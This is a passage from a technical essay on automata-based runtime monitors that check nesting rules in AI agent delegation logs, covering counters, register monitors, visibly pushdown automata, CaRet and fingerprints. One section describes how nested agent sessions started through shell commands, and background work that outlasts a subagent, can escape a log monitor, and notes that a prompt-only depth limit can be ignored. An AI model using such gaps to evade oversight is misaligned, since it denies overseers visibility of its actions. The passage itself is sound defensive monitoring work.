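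The first two theorems rest on assumptions that real agents only partly meet. One is that the number of different inputs and actions is finite. Tools accept arbitrary text, so Koohestani and colleagues assume that the arguments are either sorted into finitely many categories or limited by how much the model can generate. This assumption matters for rules that use task identifiers, but not for the nesting rule, which refers only to kinds.

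The first theorem also requires an exact abstraction. An abstraction assigns each complete situation of the running agent, including the contents of its memory, to one of finitely many states. It is exact if any two situations assigned to the same state allow the same next steps. The controller can ensure this by making the permitted actions depend only on the state, for example on the current step of a workflow. If the permitted actions also depend on a file that the abstraction ignores, the theorem does not apply.

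Even an exact abstraction only shows what the controller permits. Koohestani and colleagues therefore assume that the policy gives every permitted action a nonzero probability. A language model that never takes some of these actions produces a smaller set of logs, and a subset of a regular set may not be regular. If the model's only memory is its context window, the subset is still regular, but the automaton may have to distinguish between different contents of the window. Anthropic lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Opus 5. With an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows about 10^5,000,000 possible contents, so the theorem still holds but has no practical use for building an automaton.

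The 41-state monitor doesn't depend on any of these assumptions about the agent's memory. It needs a complete sequential log, a fixed set of kinds and a depth limit that is never exceeded.

### When the limit does not hold

A limit that exists only as an instruction in a prompt is one that the model can ignore. A monitor built for three levels then has no state for a fourth open task. If it moves to *violated*, it reports a depth violation but stops checking whether tasks end in the right order. If it ignores the extra start event, it loses track of which tasks are open. Consider this log:

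+P +T +R +R -R -T

At the last event, T ends while the first R is still open. Because the monitor ignored the second R, it matches -R to the first R and accepts -T. It also raises false alarms. If both test runs finish before T does, the monitor's list contains only T after the first -R, so it reports the second -R as a violation. Keeping only part of a deeper list can still give useful answers, but the monitor has to record that something is missing.

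The limit can also change while an agent is running. In OpenClaw, existing sessions gain or lose the delegation tools when someone changes the setting. A monitor built for a configured depth of two could therefore encounter a third level, whereas one built for five covers every permitted setting. When someone lowers the limit, deeper tasks may still be open, so the monitor must not shorten its list until they end.

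Claude Code is harder to plan for because users can raise the limit above the default. Anthropic says a running session adopts changed environment variables when the user saves the settings file, except for features that read their variables only at startup. If the depth limit isn't one of those exceptions, it can rise in the middle of a log. A monitor that uses an array can add a slot and continue with its current list, but one that uses a table needs a new table. With ten kinds, adding a fourth level increases the table from 1,112 states to 11,112.

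A depth limit also covers only the delegation it counts. Claude Code's workflow agents and agent teams have their own limits. A subagent with shell access can start another agent program as an ordinary command. The November 2026 changelog mentions Claude Code sessions that run inside other sessions. On self-hosted machines, the inner session now has its own identifier and transcript by default.

An inner session may appear in the outer log only as a shell command. A monitor that reads only that log would find the depth within the limit, but it couldn't check whether the inner session's tasks had finished. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends, so the work inside the command could outlast the subagent without raising an alarm.

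Merging the two logs makes this work visible but can break the depth limit. Suppose a subagent at level three starts a new session that counts its own three levels from zero. In the merged log, the new session is at level four and its deepest subagent is at level seven. That subagent could start another session in the same way, so unless something limits how many sessions can be nested, the merged log has no maximum depth and no finite-state monitor can check it completely.

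## When is counting enough?

Without a depth limit, a monitor needs memory that can grow, but for some rules it only has to grow very slowly. Suppose every task is of the same kind. Two lists of open tasks can then differ only in length, so a counter can replace the list. The monitor adds one at each start event, subtracts one at each end event, and reports a violation if an end event arrives when the counter is at zero. A complete log is well-nested exactly when the monitor reports no violation and the counter is at zero after the last event.

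A 20-bit counter is enough for a depth of one million, because it can represent every whole number from 0 to 1,048,575. Each further bit doubles the range. A fixed-width counter is still a finite-state monitor, and deep enough nesting will overflow it. However, an agent that started a million tasks per second and never finished one would need more than 500,000 years to overflow a 64-bit counter.

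The counter needs little memory partly because, with one kind of task, the monitor only has to check for extra end events and, once the log is complete, tasks that are still open.

### Locks and refunds

The holder of a reentrant lock may take it again without releasing it first, and the lock becomes free only when it has been released as many times as it was taken. The earlier lock rule treated a second take as a violation, which kept the number of states finite. For reentrant locks, the monitor needs one counter per lock, and it reports any release that arrives when that lock's counter is zero. Counters are no longer enough if the agent must also release different locks in the reverse of the order it took them.

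"As many refunds as charges" can mean that refunds may never outnumber the charges so far, or that the two totals must be equal at the end. The first is a safety property, and the monitor needs only the number of charges minus the number of refunds. Under the second, the monitor cannot reach a verdict until the log ends, as with equal numbers of approvals and deletions. The same counter then shows any imbalance, but it must be able to go negative if a refund may come before its charge.

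Some events cancel everything the monitor has counted, so it resets its counter to zero. *A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) describes a server that needs an earlier request for every grant and drops all pending requests when someone switches it off. The same reset works for a rule that unused approvals expire at the end of a session.

### Where counting fails

With several kinds of task, depth alone is not enough. Both example logs have the depth sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so a monitor that tracks only depth gives the same verdicts on both. It either misses the premature end of T in the faulty log or raises a false alarm on the correct one.

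One counter per kind doesn't solve the problem. After +P +T +R, all three counters are at one, and -T is a violation. After +P +R +T, all three are again at one, but -T is correct. The counters show how many tasks of each kind are open but not the order in which they started. (For tasks that run side by side, where this order may not matter, a counter per kind can be the right tool.)

No fixed number of counters is enough to check nesting when there are two or more kinds of task. Suppose a monitor has 100 control states and three counters that start at zero, never go below it and change by at most one per event. After 20 start events, each counter holds a number from 0 to 20, so the monitor can be in at most 100 × 21³ = 926,100 configurations. But 20 starts of two kinds of task can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different lists of open tasks, so at least two lists must lead to the same configuration.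 Some continuation is allowed after one of them and forbidden after the other, so the monitor gets one of the two logs wrong. Adding counters or states only delays the failure, because the number of lists doubles with every start event, while the number of configurations grows like a fixed power of the log's length.

The same argument gives a test for other rules, based on how many Myhill–Nerode classes logs of up to *n* events can reach. If that number stays below a fixed limit for all *n*, a finite-state monitor is enough. If it grows exponentially, no fixed number of counters is enough. If it grows like *n* or *n*², counters may be enough, but the growth rate alone doesn't guarantee it.

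### Register monitors

Ferrère and colleagues developed a general model for monitors that calculate. A register monitor has finitely many control states, registers and transitions. The registers hold whole numbers and start at zero. Each transition specifies a state, an event, a test on the registers, an update of the registers and a next state. At most one transition applies to any combination of state, event and register values. If none applies, the monitor halts, which amounts to the verdict *violated*. Because the number of transitions is finite, the monitor can do at most a fixed amount of arithmetic per event.

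The properties such a monitor can check depend on the operations it may use. All four types in the table can also copy one register to another.

| Type | Permitted operations | A result by Ferrère and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter | add 1, test whether two registers are equal | each additional counter lets the monitor check more |
| Adder | set to 1, add registers, test for equality | six registers are enough for every computable safety property, if the monitor may report late |
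| Linear | set to 0 or 1, add, subtract, compare sizes | four registers can replace any number of counters, without delay |
| Polynomial | the same, and multiply | even these can't check without delay that no binary number occurs twice |

The counters in this model can only go up. To check nesting with one kind of task, the monitor counts start events in one register and end events in another, and it halts if an end event arrives when the two counts are equal. Ferrère and colleagues prove that these counters can check the same properties as counters that go up and down, although it may take more of them. Two rising counters can replace one up-down counter because the difference between them gives its value.

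The two designs can still differ in memory. After a billion tasks, with no more than three ever open at once, each rising counter needs 30 bits, while an up-down counter needs only two.

### Why additional counters help

The theorem about counters is that for every *k* ≥ 1, a monitor with *k* + 1 rising counters can check some property that no monitor with *k* rising counters can check, however many control states it has. The proof uses events numbered 0 to *k*. Saraç defines the property in the research proposal *Advancing the Theory of Quantitative Algorithmic Monitoring*. It requires that at every point in the log, event *i* has occurred at least as often as event *i* + 1, for every *i* below *k*.

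For *k* = 2, the three events could be *draft*, *review* and *publish*, with the rule that there can never be more reviews than drafts or more publications than reviews. A monitor can check this with three rising counters, one for each event, but not with two. It can only compare the two counters with each other, so only their difference matters, and they can't check anything that one up-down counter couldn't.

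Only two numbers from the log so far matter: the number of drafts waiting for review, *d*, and the number of reviewed texts waiting for publication, *r*. Logs with different pairs (*d*, *r*) belong to different classes. If one log has fewer unreviewed drafts, some number of further reviews will break the rule after that log but not after the other. If *r* differs, further publications distinguish the logs in the same way.

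The shortest log that leads to a given pair has *d* + *r* drafts and *r* reviews, which is *d* + 2*r* events. Logs of up to 100 events can therefore reach 2,601 pairs. An up-down counter that changes by at most one per event has only 201 possible values after 100 events, from −100 to 100. With ten control states, that makes 2,010 configurations, so at least two pairs must share one. Even with more states or larger steps, two pairs must share a configuration once logs are long enough, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the log's length and the number of configurations only in proportion to it. Letting the monitor report late doesn't help either, because once two logs have led to the same configuration, it will give the same verdicts on both whenever the same events follow.

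### Why "one register" says little about memory

Given stronger arithmetic, a single register can hold a whole stack. Let P, T and R be the digits 1, 2 and 3 of a number in base 4. At a start event, the monitor multiplies the register by 4 and adds the digit of the new task. At an end event, it divides the register by 4. The remainder is the digit of the newest open task, which has to match the task that is ending, and the quotient becomes the new content. On the example logs, this gives:

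| Correct log | Depth | Register | Faulty log | Depth | Register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +P | 1 | 1 | +P | 1 | 1 |
| +T | 2 | 6 | +T | 2 | 6 |
| +R | 3 | 27 | +R | 3 | 27 |
| -R | 2 | 6 | -T | 2 | violated |
| -T | 1 | 1 | -R | 1 | violated |
| -P | 0 | 0 | -P | 0 | violated |

At event 4 of the faulty log, 27 divided by 4 leaves the remainder 3, which stands for R, but the event is -T.

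This monitor has one register, like the monitor that tracks only depth, but each open task lengthens the stored number by two bits. At a depth of one million, the number takes about two million bits, or 250 kilobytes, while the depth counter needs 20 bits. Counting registers would miss this difference, so memory should be measured in bits.

Any encoding needs at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists. For three kinds of task and a depth of up to one million, that is about 1.6 million bits.

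Some encodings take far more memory than the list they replace. Ferrère and colleagues show that two registers can act as a stack using only addition, subtraction and comparison. One register holds the entries in binary, and the other holds a power of two that marks the position of the newest entry. Removing an entry should halve the power of two, but the monitor can't halve with these operations, so it doubles the other register instead. The power of two grows at every start event and never shrinks, so a long log can use a lot of memory even if its nesting is shallow.

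Ferrère and colleagues also give a set of operations that let one register replace any number of registers, including raising to a power and finding how many times a prime divides a number. A monitor could then store two counters *a* and *b* as the single number 2^*a* × 3^*b*. If *a* is one million, that number has more than a million bits, although *a* fits in 20 bits.

A large register is also of limited use if the monitor can't read it fast enough. The table's rule that no binary number may occur twice resembles a rule that no task identifier may occur twice. Any set of the 2^*n* numbers with *n* digits may have occurred already, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible sets. A polynomial monitor can store the set in one huge number. But it can do only a fixed amount of arithmetic for each digit it reads, so it can't distinguish all the possible sets by the time the next number ends.

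### Approximate answers with fewer counters

A monitor with too few counters for an exact answer may still give a useful bound. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) studies monitors that output a number instead of a verdict. Its main example is the maximal response time, the largest number of events between a request and its answer. For one type of request, with at most one open at a time, two counters give the exact value. One measures the current response time and the other stores the maximum so far. When the current time reaches the maximum, the monitor continues counting in the second counter and resets the first.

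For two types of request, the same method uses four counters. Henzinger and Saraç argue informally that three are not enough, because when a request of each type is open, a monitor with three counters has to ignore one of the requests or give up one of the stored maxima. The counting argument above supports this. The two current times and the two maxima can vary independently, so the number of possible situations grows with the fourth power of the log's length, while the number that three counters can distinguish grows only with the third power.

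With three counters, the monitor can store both maxima and use the third counter for the current response time, giving priority to type 1 when both types are waiting. The result for type 1 is exact, and the result for type 2 is never too high. Consider this log:

request 1, request 2, other, answer 1, other, other, answer 2

Four events lie between request 2 and its answer. If the shared counter starts counting for request 2 only after answer 1, it counts two of them. This count is a lower bound on the delay, so it can prove that a response took too long but not that every response was fast enough.

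With two counters, the monitor can still give one lower bound for both types. It stores the bound in one counter and raises it only after using the other to find a longer response time for each type in turn. Even a finite-state monitor can give a lower bound by counting up to a fixed maximum, and each extra state lets it count one step further. Henzinger and Saraç also construct a property for which no number of counters gives the exact value, but adding a counter always allows a better approximation.

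When tasks are nested, a monitor could use a spare register to store the depth at which one chosen task started. It could then check that task without storing the whole list.

Later work applies register monitors to statistics about a log. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) adapts them to monitor fairness, using monitors that can divide and that output an interval of real numbers. Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2020) study monitors that report the most frequent event, which for an agent might be the tool it calls most often. They prove that a monitor that is correct after every event needs a number of counters proportional to the number of event types.

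Four counters are enough to find the most frequent kind of event in a log if the monitor only has to settle on the right answer eventually and the log comes from a connected Markov chain. Such a chain is a random process with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current one and every state can be reached from every other. The monitor compares two kinds of event at a time. It counts both over a stretch of the log, keeps the more frequent one as its current answer, and tests that one against a new candidate over a slightly longer stretch. Two counters count the events, and the other two track the length of the stretch and the position in it.

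With probability one, the answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but it may be wrong after any particular event. The model doesn't cover an agent that reads files at first and then only runs tests, because its early states can't recur.

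## What can a monitor with a stack check, and how is one built?

Counters lose the order in which open tasks of different kinds started. To check that order at any depth, a monitor can store the open tasks themselves on a stack. On the example logs, it does the following:

| Event | Correct log | Stack afterwards | Faulty log | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +P: add P | P | +P: add P | P |
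| 2 | +T: add T | P, T | +T: add T | P, T |
| 3 | +R: add R | P, T, R | +R: add R | P, T, R |
| 4 | -R: remove R, match | P, T | -T: remove R, mismatch | violated |
| 5 | -T: remove T, match | P | -R | violated |
| 6 | -P: remove P, match | empty | -P | violated |

At event 4 of the faulty log, the R on top of the stack shows that T has ended before one of its descendants. The monitor can then discard the stack.

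The monitor adds or removes one entry per event, so the work per event stays the same however long the log gets. Its memory use depends on how many tasks are open at once.

### Visibly pushdown automata

The formal model of such a monitor is the visibly pushdown automaton. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of stack symbols, and it sorts events into three types:

- At a start event, the current state and the event determine the next state and the symbol to add.
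- At an end event, the machine removes the newest symbol. The next state depends on the current state, the event and that symbol, or on a special marker if the stack is empty.
- At any other event, the next state depends only on the current state and the event, and the stack doesn't change.

The machine accepts a log if it is in an accepting state when the log ends, whatever is left on the stack. For the parent-child property, it needs only two states, *undecided* and *violated*, and three stack symbols, P, T and R. The finite-state monitor with a depth limit of three has 41 states.

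Kurt Mehlhorn introduced these machines as input-driven pushdown automata. *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* (Okhotin and Salomaa, 2014) recounts that Alur and Madhusudan reintroduced them in 2004 as visibly pushdown automata. Alur and Madhusudan later described the same logs as nested words, which are sequences of events with an edge from each start event to its matching end event. In the correct log, the edges connect events 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4.

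The faulty log has the same edges, because the matching depends only on each event's type, not its label. Its innermost edge connects +R to -T, and this label mismatch is the violation. If edges instead connected the start and end of each task, the edges for T and R would cross, and the result would not be a nested word.

Nested words also describe XML documents, where opening and closing tags correspond to start and end events. The overview *Nested Words* notes that an automaton for them reads from left to right and handles each edge as it arrives, which suits programs that process a document as a stream. A delegation log also arrives as a stream. The monitor can tell from the name of a Claude Code event whether to add a stack entry (`SubagentStart`) or remove one (`SubagentStop`).

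A stack can also check some rules that don't have this form. *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, by Decker, Leucker and Thoma, gives the example of a sequence of *a*'s, then one *b*, then the same number of *a*'s. For an agent, this could be "read as many files after the edit as before it". A stack machine adds an entry at each read before the edit and removes one at each read after it. The event type "read" alone doesn't determine whether to add or remove an entry, so the property is context-free but not visibly pushdown.

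### Combining and comparing rules

Suppose two rules about the same log, A and B, each have a visibly pushdown monitor. Both monitors add and remove stack entries at the same events, so their stacks always have the same height. A single machine can therefore run both by tracking a pair of states and storing pairs of symbols on one stack. It checks "A and B" if it accepts when both monitors accept, or "A or B" if it accepts when at least one does. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of A's monitor gives a monitor for "not A", provided A's monitor has exactly one move at each step.

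Context-free properties in general don't combine this well. Suppose a log contains all drafts first, then all reviews, then all publications. A stack machine can check that there are as many reviews as drafts by adding an entry for each draft and removing one for each review. Another can check that there are as many publications as reviews, but it has to add an entry for each review instead of removing one. One stack can't do both, and no context-free grammar generates exactly the logs whose three blocks are equal in length, which is a textbook result.

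The negation of a context-free property isn't always context-free either. Joining two context-free properties with *or* always gives a context-free property, and "A and B" means the same as "not (not A or not B)". If negation always gave a context-free property too, *and* would as well, but it doesn't always.

Before deployment, a developer may want to know whether a rule forbids anything at all. No algorithm can answer this in every case for pushdown automata on infinite logs. Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) use this known result in *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* to show that checking a system against such specifications is undecidable. Visibly pushdown automata are easier to analyse. Okhotin and Salomaa report that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one deterministic machine accepts every log that another accepts. A developer can use such an algorithm to check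 whether an existing rule already implies a new one. If the machines can have several moves available at a step, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

These results require the machines to agree on which events add entries and which remove them. Ferles, Stephens and Dillig (2020), in *Verifying Correct Usage of Context-Free API Protocols*, study a case where they don't agree. Their tool analyses Java programs that use libraries with nested operations, such as reentrant locks or functions that save and restore a state. The program's calls and returns are also nested, but their nesting need not match that of the library operations, so methods for visibly pushdown automata don't solve the problem. The tool has to compare two context-free grammars. No algorithm can do this in every case, but existing tools handle many practical ones.

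Checking the same rules is much easier for a monitor, because it examines a single run. Henzinger and Saraç give this as the reason monitoring need not be limited to finite-state machines. A monitor can keep a stack for the tasks and a counter for each lock, even though no visibly pushdown automaton combines them.

### Removing guesses

A machine built from a formula about the future often has several possible moves at a step, because the right move depends on later events. It accepts a log if at least one sequence of moves leads to an accepting state. A monitor processes each step before those later events happen, so it has to follow all the possible sequences at once.

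A monitor for an ordinary finite automaton only needs to track the set of states the automaton could be in. With a stack, each possible run may have different stack contents, and in a general pushdown automaton the stacks may also differ in height. Some context-free properties cannot be checked by any deterministic pushdown automaton. One example is the set of logs that read the same forwards and backwards, because no event marks the middle.

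In a visibly pushdown automaton, all runs add and remove entries at the same events. Von Braunmühl and Verbeek used this fact to construct an equivalent deterministic machine, which Okhotin and Salomaa describe in full. It stores a set of pairs (*p*, *q*), where *p* is a state that the original machine could have been in just after the current task started, and *q* is a state that the same run could be in now. The set changes as follows:

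1. At a start event, the new machine puts its current set on the stack, together with the event. It then begins a new set, with a pair (*r*, *r*) for every state *r* that the original machine could enter at this event.
2. At an event that is neither a start nor an end, it updates the second state in each pair.
3. At an end event, it removes the saved set and extends the runs in it across the whole subtask. A saved pair (*p*, *q*) becomes (*p*, *t*) if the original machine could go from *q* to some *r* at the start event, from *r* to some *s* during the subtask, and from *s* to *t* at the end event.

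In the last step, the original machine must remove the same symbol it added at the start event. The new machine doesn't store this symbol, because it can compute the possible symbols from the saved set and the saved event.

If the original machine has *n* states, there are *n*² pairs of states and 2^(*n*²) sets of pairs. Ten states give 2^100 sets, or about 10^30, which is too many to list in a transition table. But a monitor that computes each set as it reads the log needs only 100 bits for the current set, plus 100 bits and a label for the start event for each open task. With ten kinds of task, each label takes 4 bits, so a monitor with five tasks open needs 620 bits.

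Alur and Madhusudan proved that some properties require this many states. In their example, a task lists pairs of numbers smaller than *n*. It then logs one number just before its end event, and another number follows just after. The log is correct if these two numbers form one of the listed pairs. A nondeterministic machine can guess the pair at the beginning and check the guess later, which takes 8*n* + 1 states. A deterministic machine has to store which of the *n*² possible pairs have appeared, so it needs at least 2^(*n*²) states. Okhotin and Salomaa point out that the stack contributes little here, since a finite automaton could check the same property with about that many states.

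### What else an entry can hold

A stack entry can hold more than the kind of a task. When a task delegates, the monitor can save its information about that task on the stack, start afresh for the subtask, and restore the saved information when the subtask ends. This lets it check several rules that don't concern the order in which tasks end.

One such rule is that a subtask never holds a permission that its parent lacked when delegating. Suppose start events list the new task's permissions, and later events can grant or revoke the running task's permissions. The monitor stores the running task's current permissions. At a start event, it checks that this set includes all the subtask's permissions and saves the parent's set on the stack. If a later event grants the subtask another permission, the monitor checks that the saved set includes it.

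The monitor must restore the earlier permission set at the end event to check sibling delegations correctly. Suppose P may read and write, and it delegates to T with permission only to read. After T ends, P delegates to R with permission to write. This is allowed because P may write, but a monitor still using T's permissions would raise a false alarm.

Another rule is that before a task ends, it must close every file it opened. For a fixed list of files, the monitor stores the set of files that the running task has opened and not yet closed. A new subtask starts with an empty set, and it is a violation if the set is not empty when a task ends. If a subtask may also close its parent's files, the monitor records in its state which of them the subtask closes, then removes them from the parent's set after restoring it.

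One bit per stack entry is enough to check the rule that a write may happen only if some enclosing task has approval. The bit records whether that entry's task or any task enclosing it has approval.

A monitor with a stack can check all three rules, but two of them need less memory if something else guarantees that tasks end in the right order. Every task inside an approved task counts as approved, so a monitor for the approval rule only has to count nesting levels, starting with the outermost approved task. When the count returns to zero, writing is no longer allowed.

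Permissions behave similarly. As long as no violation has occurred, each saved set contains every set above it on the stack, so the monitor can store, for each permission, just the greatest depth at which an open task holds it. With ten permissions and a depth of one million, the stack takes ten million bits, while one counter per permission and one for the current depth take 220 bits in total.

No fixed number of counters is enough to check the rule about files if each task can open its own copy of the same file. Even with a single file, each of *D* open tasks may or may not have a copy to close, which gives 2^*D* possibilities. Any two of these lead to different verdicts on some continuation, so the earlier counting argument applies.

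### Writing the rules in CaRet

In 2004, Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, introduced CaRet, an extension of LTL for rules of this sort. LTL has one notion of the next event, and CaRet has three ways to move through a log:

- The *global* successor is the next event, as in LTL.
- The *local* successor, which Alur and colleagues call abstract, skips completed subtasks. From a start event, it jumps to the matching end event. From any other event, it is the next event, unless that is an end event, in which case there is no local successor.
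- The *caller* is the start event of the innermost task that is open around the current event.

In the correct log, the global successor of +T is +R, its local successor is -T and its caller is +P. Each of the temporal operators comes in all three versions. "Caller-eventually *a*", for instance, means that *a* holds at the current event or at some start event further up the chain of callers. With "approved" as a label on the start events of approved tasks, the rule about writing becomes

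always (write → caller-eventually approved)

LTL cannot look up this chain. The nearest formula in LTL with past operators is "always (write → once approved)", which also accepts a write after an approved task has ended. In the log "+P, +T (approved), -T, write, -P", the approved task T ends before the write. The caller of the write is P, which has no approval, so the CaRet formula correctly forbids the write.

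The rule about files uses the local operators instead:

always (open *f* → locally eventually close *f*)

Each file *f* has one such formula. Because the local path skips subtasks, the task that opened the file has to close it itself. The path also stops when the task ends, so a later close by the parent doesn't count.

For tasks of kind T, the parent-child property becomes "always (+T → not local-next not -T)", and P and R have similar formulas. The double negation means that if +T has a matching end event, that event must be a -T. In the faulty log, the formula for R fails at event 3, since the local successor of +R is -T. Without the two negations, the formula would also require every task to end. Alur and colleagues use the same pair of formulas to distinguish partial from total correctness. Partial correctness, which is a safety property, requires a procedure to give the right result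 if it finishes. Total correctness also requires the procedure to finish, so it isn't a safety property.

The caller operators can also express rules about the path between two open tasks. Alur and colleagues' example requires that a module A run only inside a module B, with no call to an overriding module C in between. For an agent, A could be a deployment, B a release task and C any task that reads untrusted web pages. CaRet can also limit how many tasks of some kind are open at once, for example to ten, but it can't require that *some* limit exists without specifying the number. Decker and colleagues note that it also doesn't cover all visibly pushdown properties.

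### From formulas to monitors

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Rosu, Chen and Ball, 2007) presents ptCaRet, a version of CaRet that refers to the past and gives especially simple monitors. Its operators can treat a completed subtask as a start event followed by an end event. As with past formulas in LTL, the monitor stores one bit for each ordinary temporal operator. For each operator that skips subtasks, it puts one bit on the stack when a task starts and removes it when the task ends. A formula with four ordinary operators and three that skip subtasks therefore takes four bits of state and three bits per open task.

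For example, suppose that a task may commit a change only if it has carried out a review itself. One bit records whether the running task has done so:

| Event | Bit afterwards | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +P | 0 | 0 |
| review | 1 | 0 |
| +T | 0 | 0, 1 |
| -T | 1 | 0 |
| commit | 1 | 0 |

The monitor allows the commit because the end of T restored P's bit. If T had tried to commit, the bit would have been 0 and the monitor would have reported a violation. Because the rule refers only to the past, the monitor doesn't need the construction with 2^(*n*²) states.

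Decker and colleagues start from formulas about the future. Their monitors split the verdict *undecided* into *presumably true* and *presumably false*. A rule is presumably true if nothing has broken it so far, and presumably false if it requires something that hasn't happened yet. These verdicts are useful when an agent stops unexpectedly. If the log ends after +P +T +R, the parent-child property is presumably true, while "every started task eventually ends" is presumably false.

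End events can turn a presumption into a final verdict. After a task opens a file, the rule that it must close the file is presumably false until the task does so. If the task ends first, the rule is violated, because the task's local path has no further events. The end of the task is therefore a deadline for closing the file, whereas the LTL rule "every open is eventually followed by a close" sets no deadline.

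Decker and colleagues build the monitor by rewriting the formula into what must hold now and what must hold at the next event. For example, "*a* until *b*" holds if *b* holds now, or if *a* holds now and "*a* until *b*" holds at the next event. With the local operators, part of the formula cannot be checked until a subtask has ended. Deeper nesting can leave more parts postponed, so rewriting alone would produce an unlimited number of different formulas. The monitor therefore stores the postponed parts on a stack. It can have several possible moves at a step, each with its own verdict, and it outputs the most favourable verdict. A version of the construction that uses pairs of states makes the monitor deterministic.

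This monitor never gives a final verdict that later events could contradict, but it may give one later than necessary. Suppose one part of a rule requires a task to confirm a rollback after requesting it, and another part forbids any confirmation after the request. Once the task requests a rollback, no continuation can satisfy the rule, but the rewriting monitor outputs only *presumably false* because it checks the two parts separately.

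Decker and colleagues give another construction, which reports such violations as soon as they become unavoidable. It resembles the search for dead ends that Bauer and colleagues use for LTL, but a dead end is now a combination of a state and a whole stack from which no continuation is acceptable. There are infinitely many combinations of state and stack, but a finite automaton that reads the stack from the top down can recognise all the dead ends. The monitor can store with each stack entry which states of this automaton would accept the part of the stack below, so it doesn't have to reread the stack after every event.

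The rule can also be a grammar. JavaMOP, a tool that generates monitors for Java programs, accepts context-free grammars. Meredith and co-authors based its monitors for these grammars on LR parsing, a technique that many compilers use to read source code. An LR parser detects an error at the first symbol after which nothing that follows could make the input valid, and a monitor should report a violation at that same point. The grammar that Ferles and colleagues give for a reentrant lock looks like the one for well-nested logs, with lock and unlock in place of +T and -T. It applies separately to each lock, so a monitor needs one parser stack per lock.

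### When one event closes several tasks

All these methods assume that each end event closes exactly one task. Cancellation breaks this assumption. If a user cancels T while R is running inside it, the agent system may stop both tasks and record only one event:

+P +T +R cancel-T -P

There is no violation here, since R and T are both closed when P ends. But a visibly pushdown automaton removes at most one stack entry at the cancellation. T is still on the stack when -P arrives, so the monitor described above raises a false alarm.

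Adding more states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose *m* tasks start inside one another, each of kind P or R, followed by a T and *m* more tasks of kind R inside it. T is then cancelled, and the outer *m* tasks end. The cancellation and the *m* end events together remove at most *m* + 1 entries, all from T and the tasks inside it. The machine therefore never reaches the entries for the outer tasks, and its only information about them is what its state recorded when T started. There are 2^*m* possible lists of outer tasks, so a machine with 1,000 states can't distinguish them all once *m* reaches ten. On some log, it will accept end events in the wrong order or reject end events in the right order.

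A programmer can easily avoid this by having the monitor remove entries until it has removed the T. A single cancellation may take many steps, but the monitor can't remove more entries than it has added, so the average work per event stays small, and memory use doesn't increase. But the programmer loses the guarantee that rules can be combined and guesses eliminated, because the number of entries to remove now depends on the contents of the stack.

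Operator precedence languages restore this guarantee. Robert Floyd introduced the grammars behind them in 1963 for reading arithmetic expressions, where 2 + 3 × 4 requires doing the multiplication before the addition. A fixed table states, for each pair of symbols, which one binds more tightly or whether they belong together. A machine for such a language compares the newest entry on its stack with the next event, and it may remove several entries before it moves on. In the log with the cancellation, the comparisons after event 3 are:

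| Newest entry | Next event | Relation in the table | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | cancel-T | R has to close first | remove R and compare again |
| T | cancel-T | they belong together | remove T and read the next event |
| P | -P | they belong together | remove P |

The table contains no relation for R and -T, so the monitor still reports a premature end of T as a violation. All machines that use the same table remove stack entries at the same points in the log, so one can combine, negate and determinise them much as one can visibly pushdown automata, which are a special case of these machines.

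Chiari, Mandrioli and Pradella designed precedence oriented temporal logic (POTL) for these languages. CaRet matches start and end events at most one to one, whereas POTL can relate a single cancellation to every task that it closed. POTL can therefore express a rule such as "no cancellation closes a deployment that is still running", even if the cancellation names a task several levels above the deployment.

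If the log format can still change, a simpler solution is for the agent system to write an end event for every task that a cancellation closes, innermost first, and mark each one as cancelled. The example then becomes +P +T +R -R -T -P, with -R and -T marked. Each end event again closes one task, and the rule about deployments only has to forbid a marked end event for a deployment.

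## Can unlimited nesting be checked in less memory than a stack takes?

A stack monitor stores the label of every open task, so its memory grows with the nesting depth. A monitor can need less memory, but only if it uses random numbers and is allowed to raise some alarms late. In this section, the monitor checks whether a complete log is well-nested.

### Without random numbers

Suppose a log begins with *m* start events, each for one of *k* kinds of task. The open tasks can form *k*^*m* different lists. As in the proof for capped depth, the end events that correctly close one list, newest task first, are wrong after any other list. A deterministic monitor, which always does the same thing on the same input, therefore needs a different memory content for each list. With *b* bits it has 2^*b* possible contents, so *b* must be at least *m* log₂ *k*.

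For a million open tasks of two kinds, the lower bound is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A stack with one bit per task takes exactly that much. With ten kinds, the lower bound is 3.3 million bits, and a stack with four bits per label takes 4 million. No deterministic monitor can use much less memory than a stack. This holds even if the monitor gives its verdict only at the end, because the continuation in the proof completes one log correctly and the other incorrectly.

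The bound depends on the depth of the log's nesting, not its length. If at most five tasks are open at once, and each is one of ten kinds, 17 bits are enough for a log of a billion events. The memory-saving methods below therefore matter only for nesting far deeper than the default limits of one to five levels in current agent systems.

### A fingerprint of the open tasks

A randomised monitor can replace the list of open tasks with a fingerprint, a single number that depends on the whole list. Before the log starts, the monitor picks a random number α between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a fixed prime. It gives P, T and R the codes 1, 2 and 3. When a task starts at depth *h*, the monitor adds the task's code times α^*h*. When an end event arrives at depth *h*, the monitor subtracts the code for the kind given in the event, times α^*h*. After each step, it divides the result by *p* and keeps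 only the remainder.

With *p* = 101 and α = 10, the weights for depths 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 100 and 91. On the example logs, this gives:

| Event | Correct log | Fingerprint | Faulty log | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +P: add 1 × 10 | 10 | +P: add 1 × 10 | 10 |
| 2 | +T: add 2 × 100 | 8 | +T: add 2 × 100 | 8 |
| 3 | +R: add 3 × 91 | 79 | +R: add 3 × 91 | 79 |
| 4 | -R: subtract 3 × 91 | 8 | -T: subtract 2 × 91 | 99 |
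| 5 | -T: subtract 2 × 100 | 10 | -R: subtract 3 × 100 | 1 |
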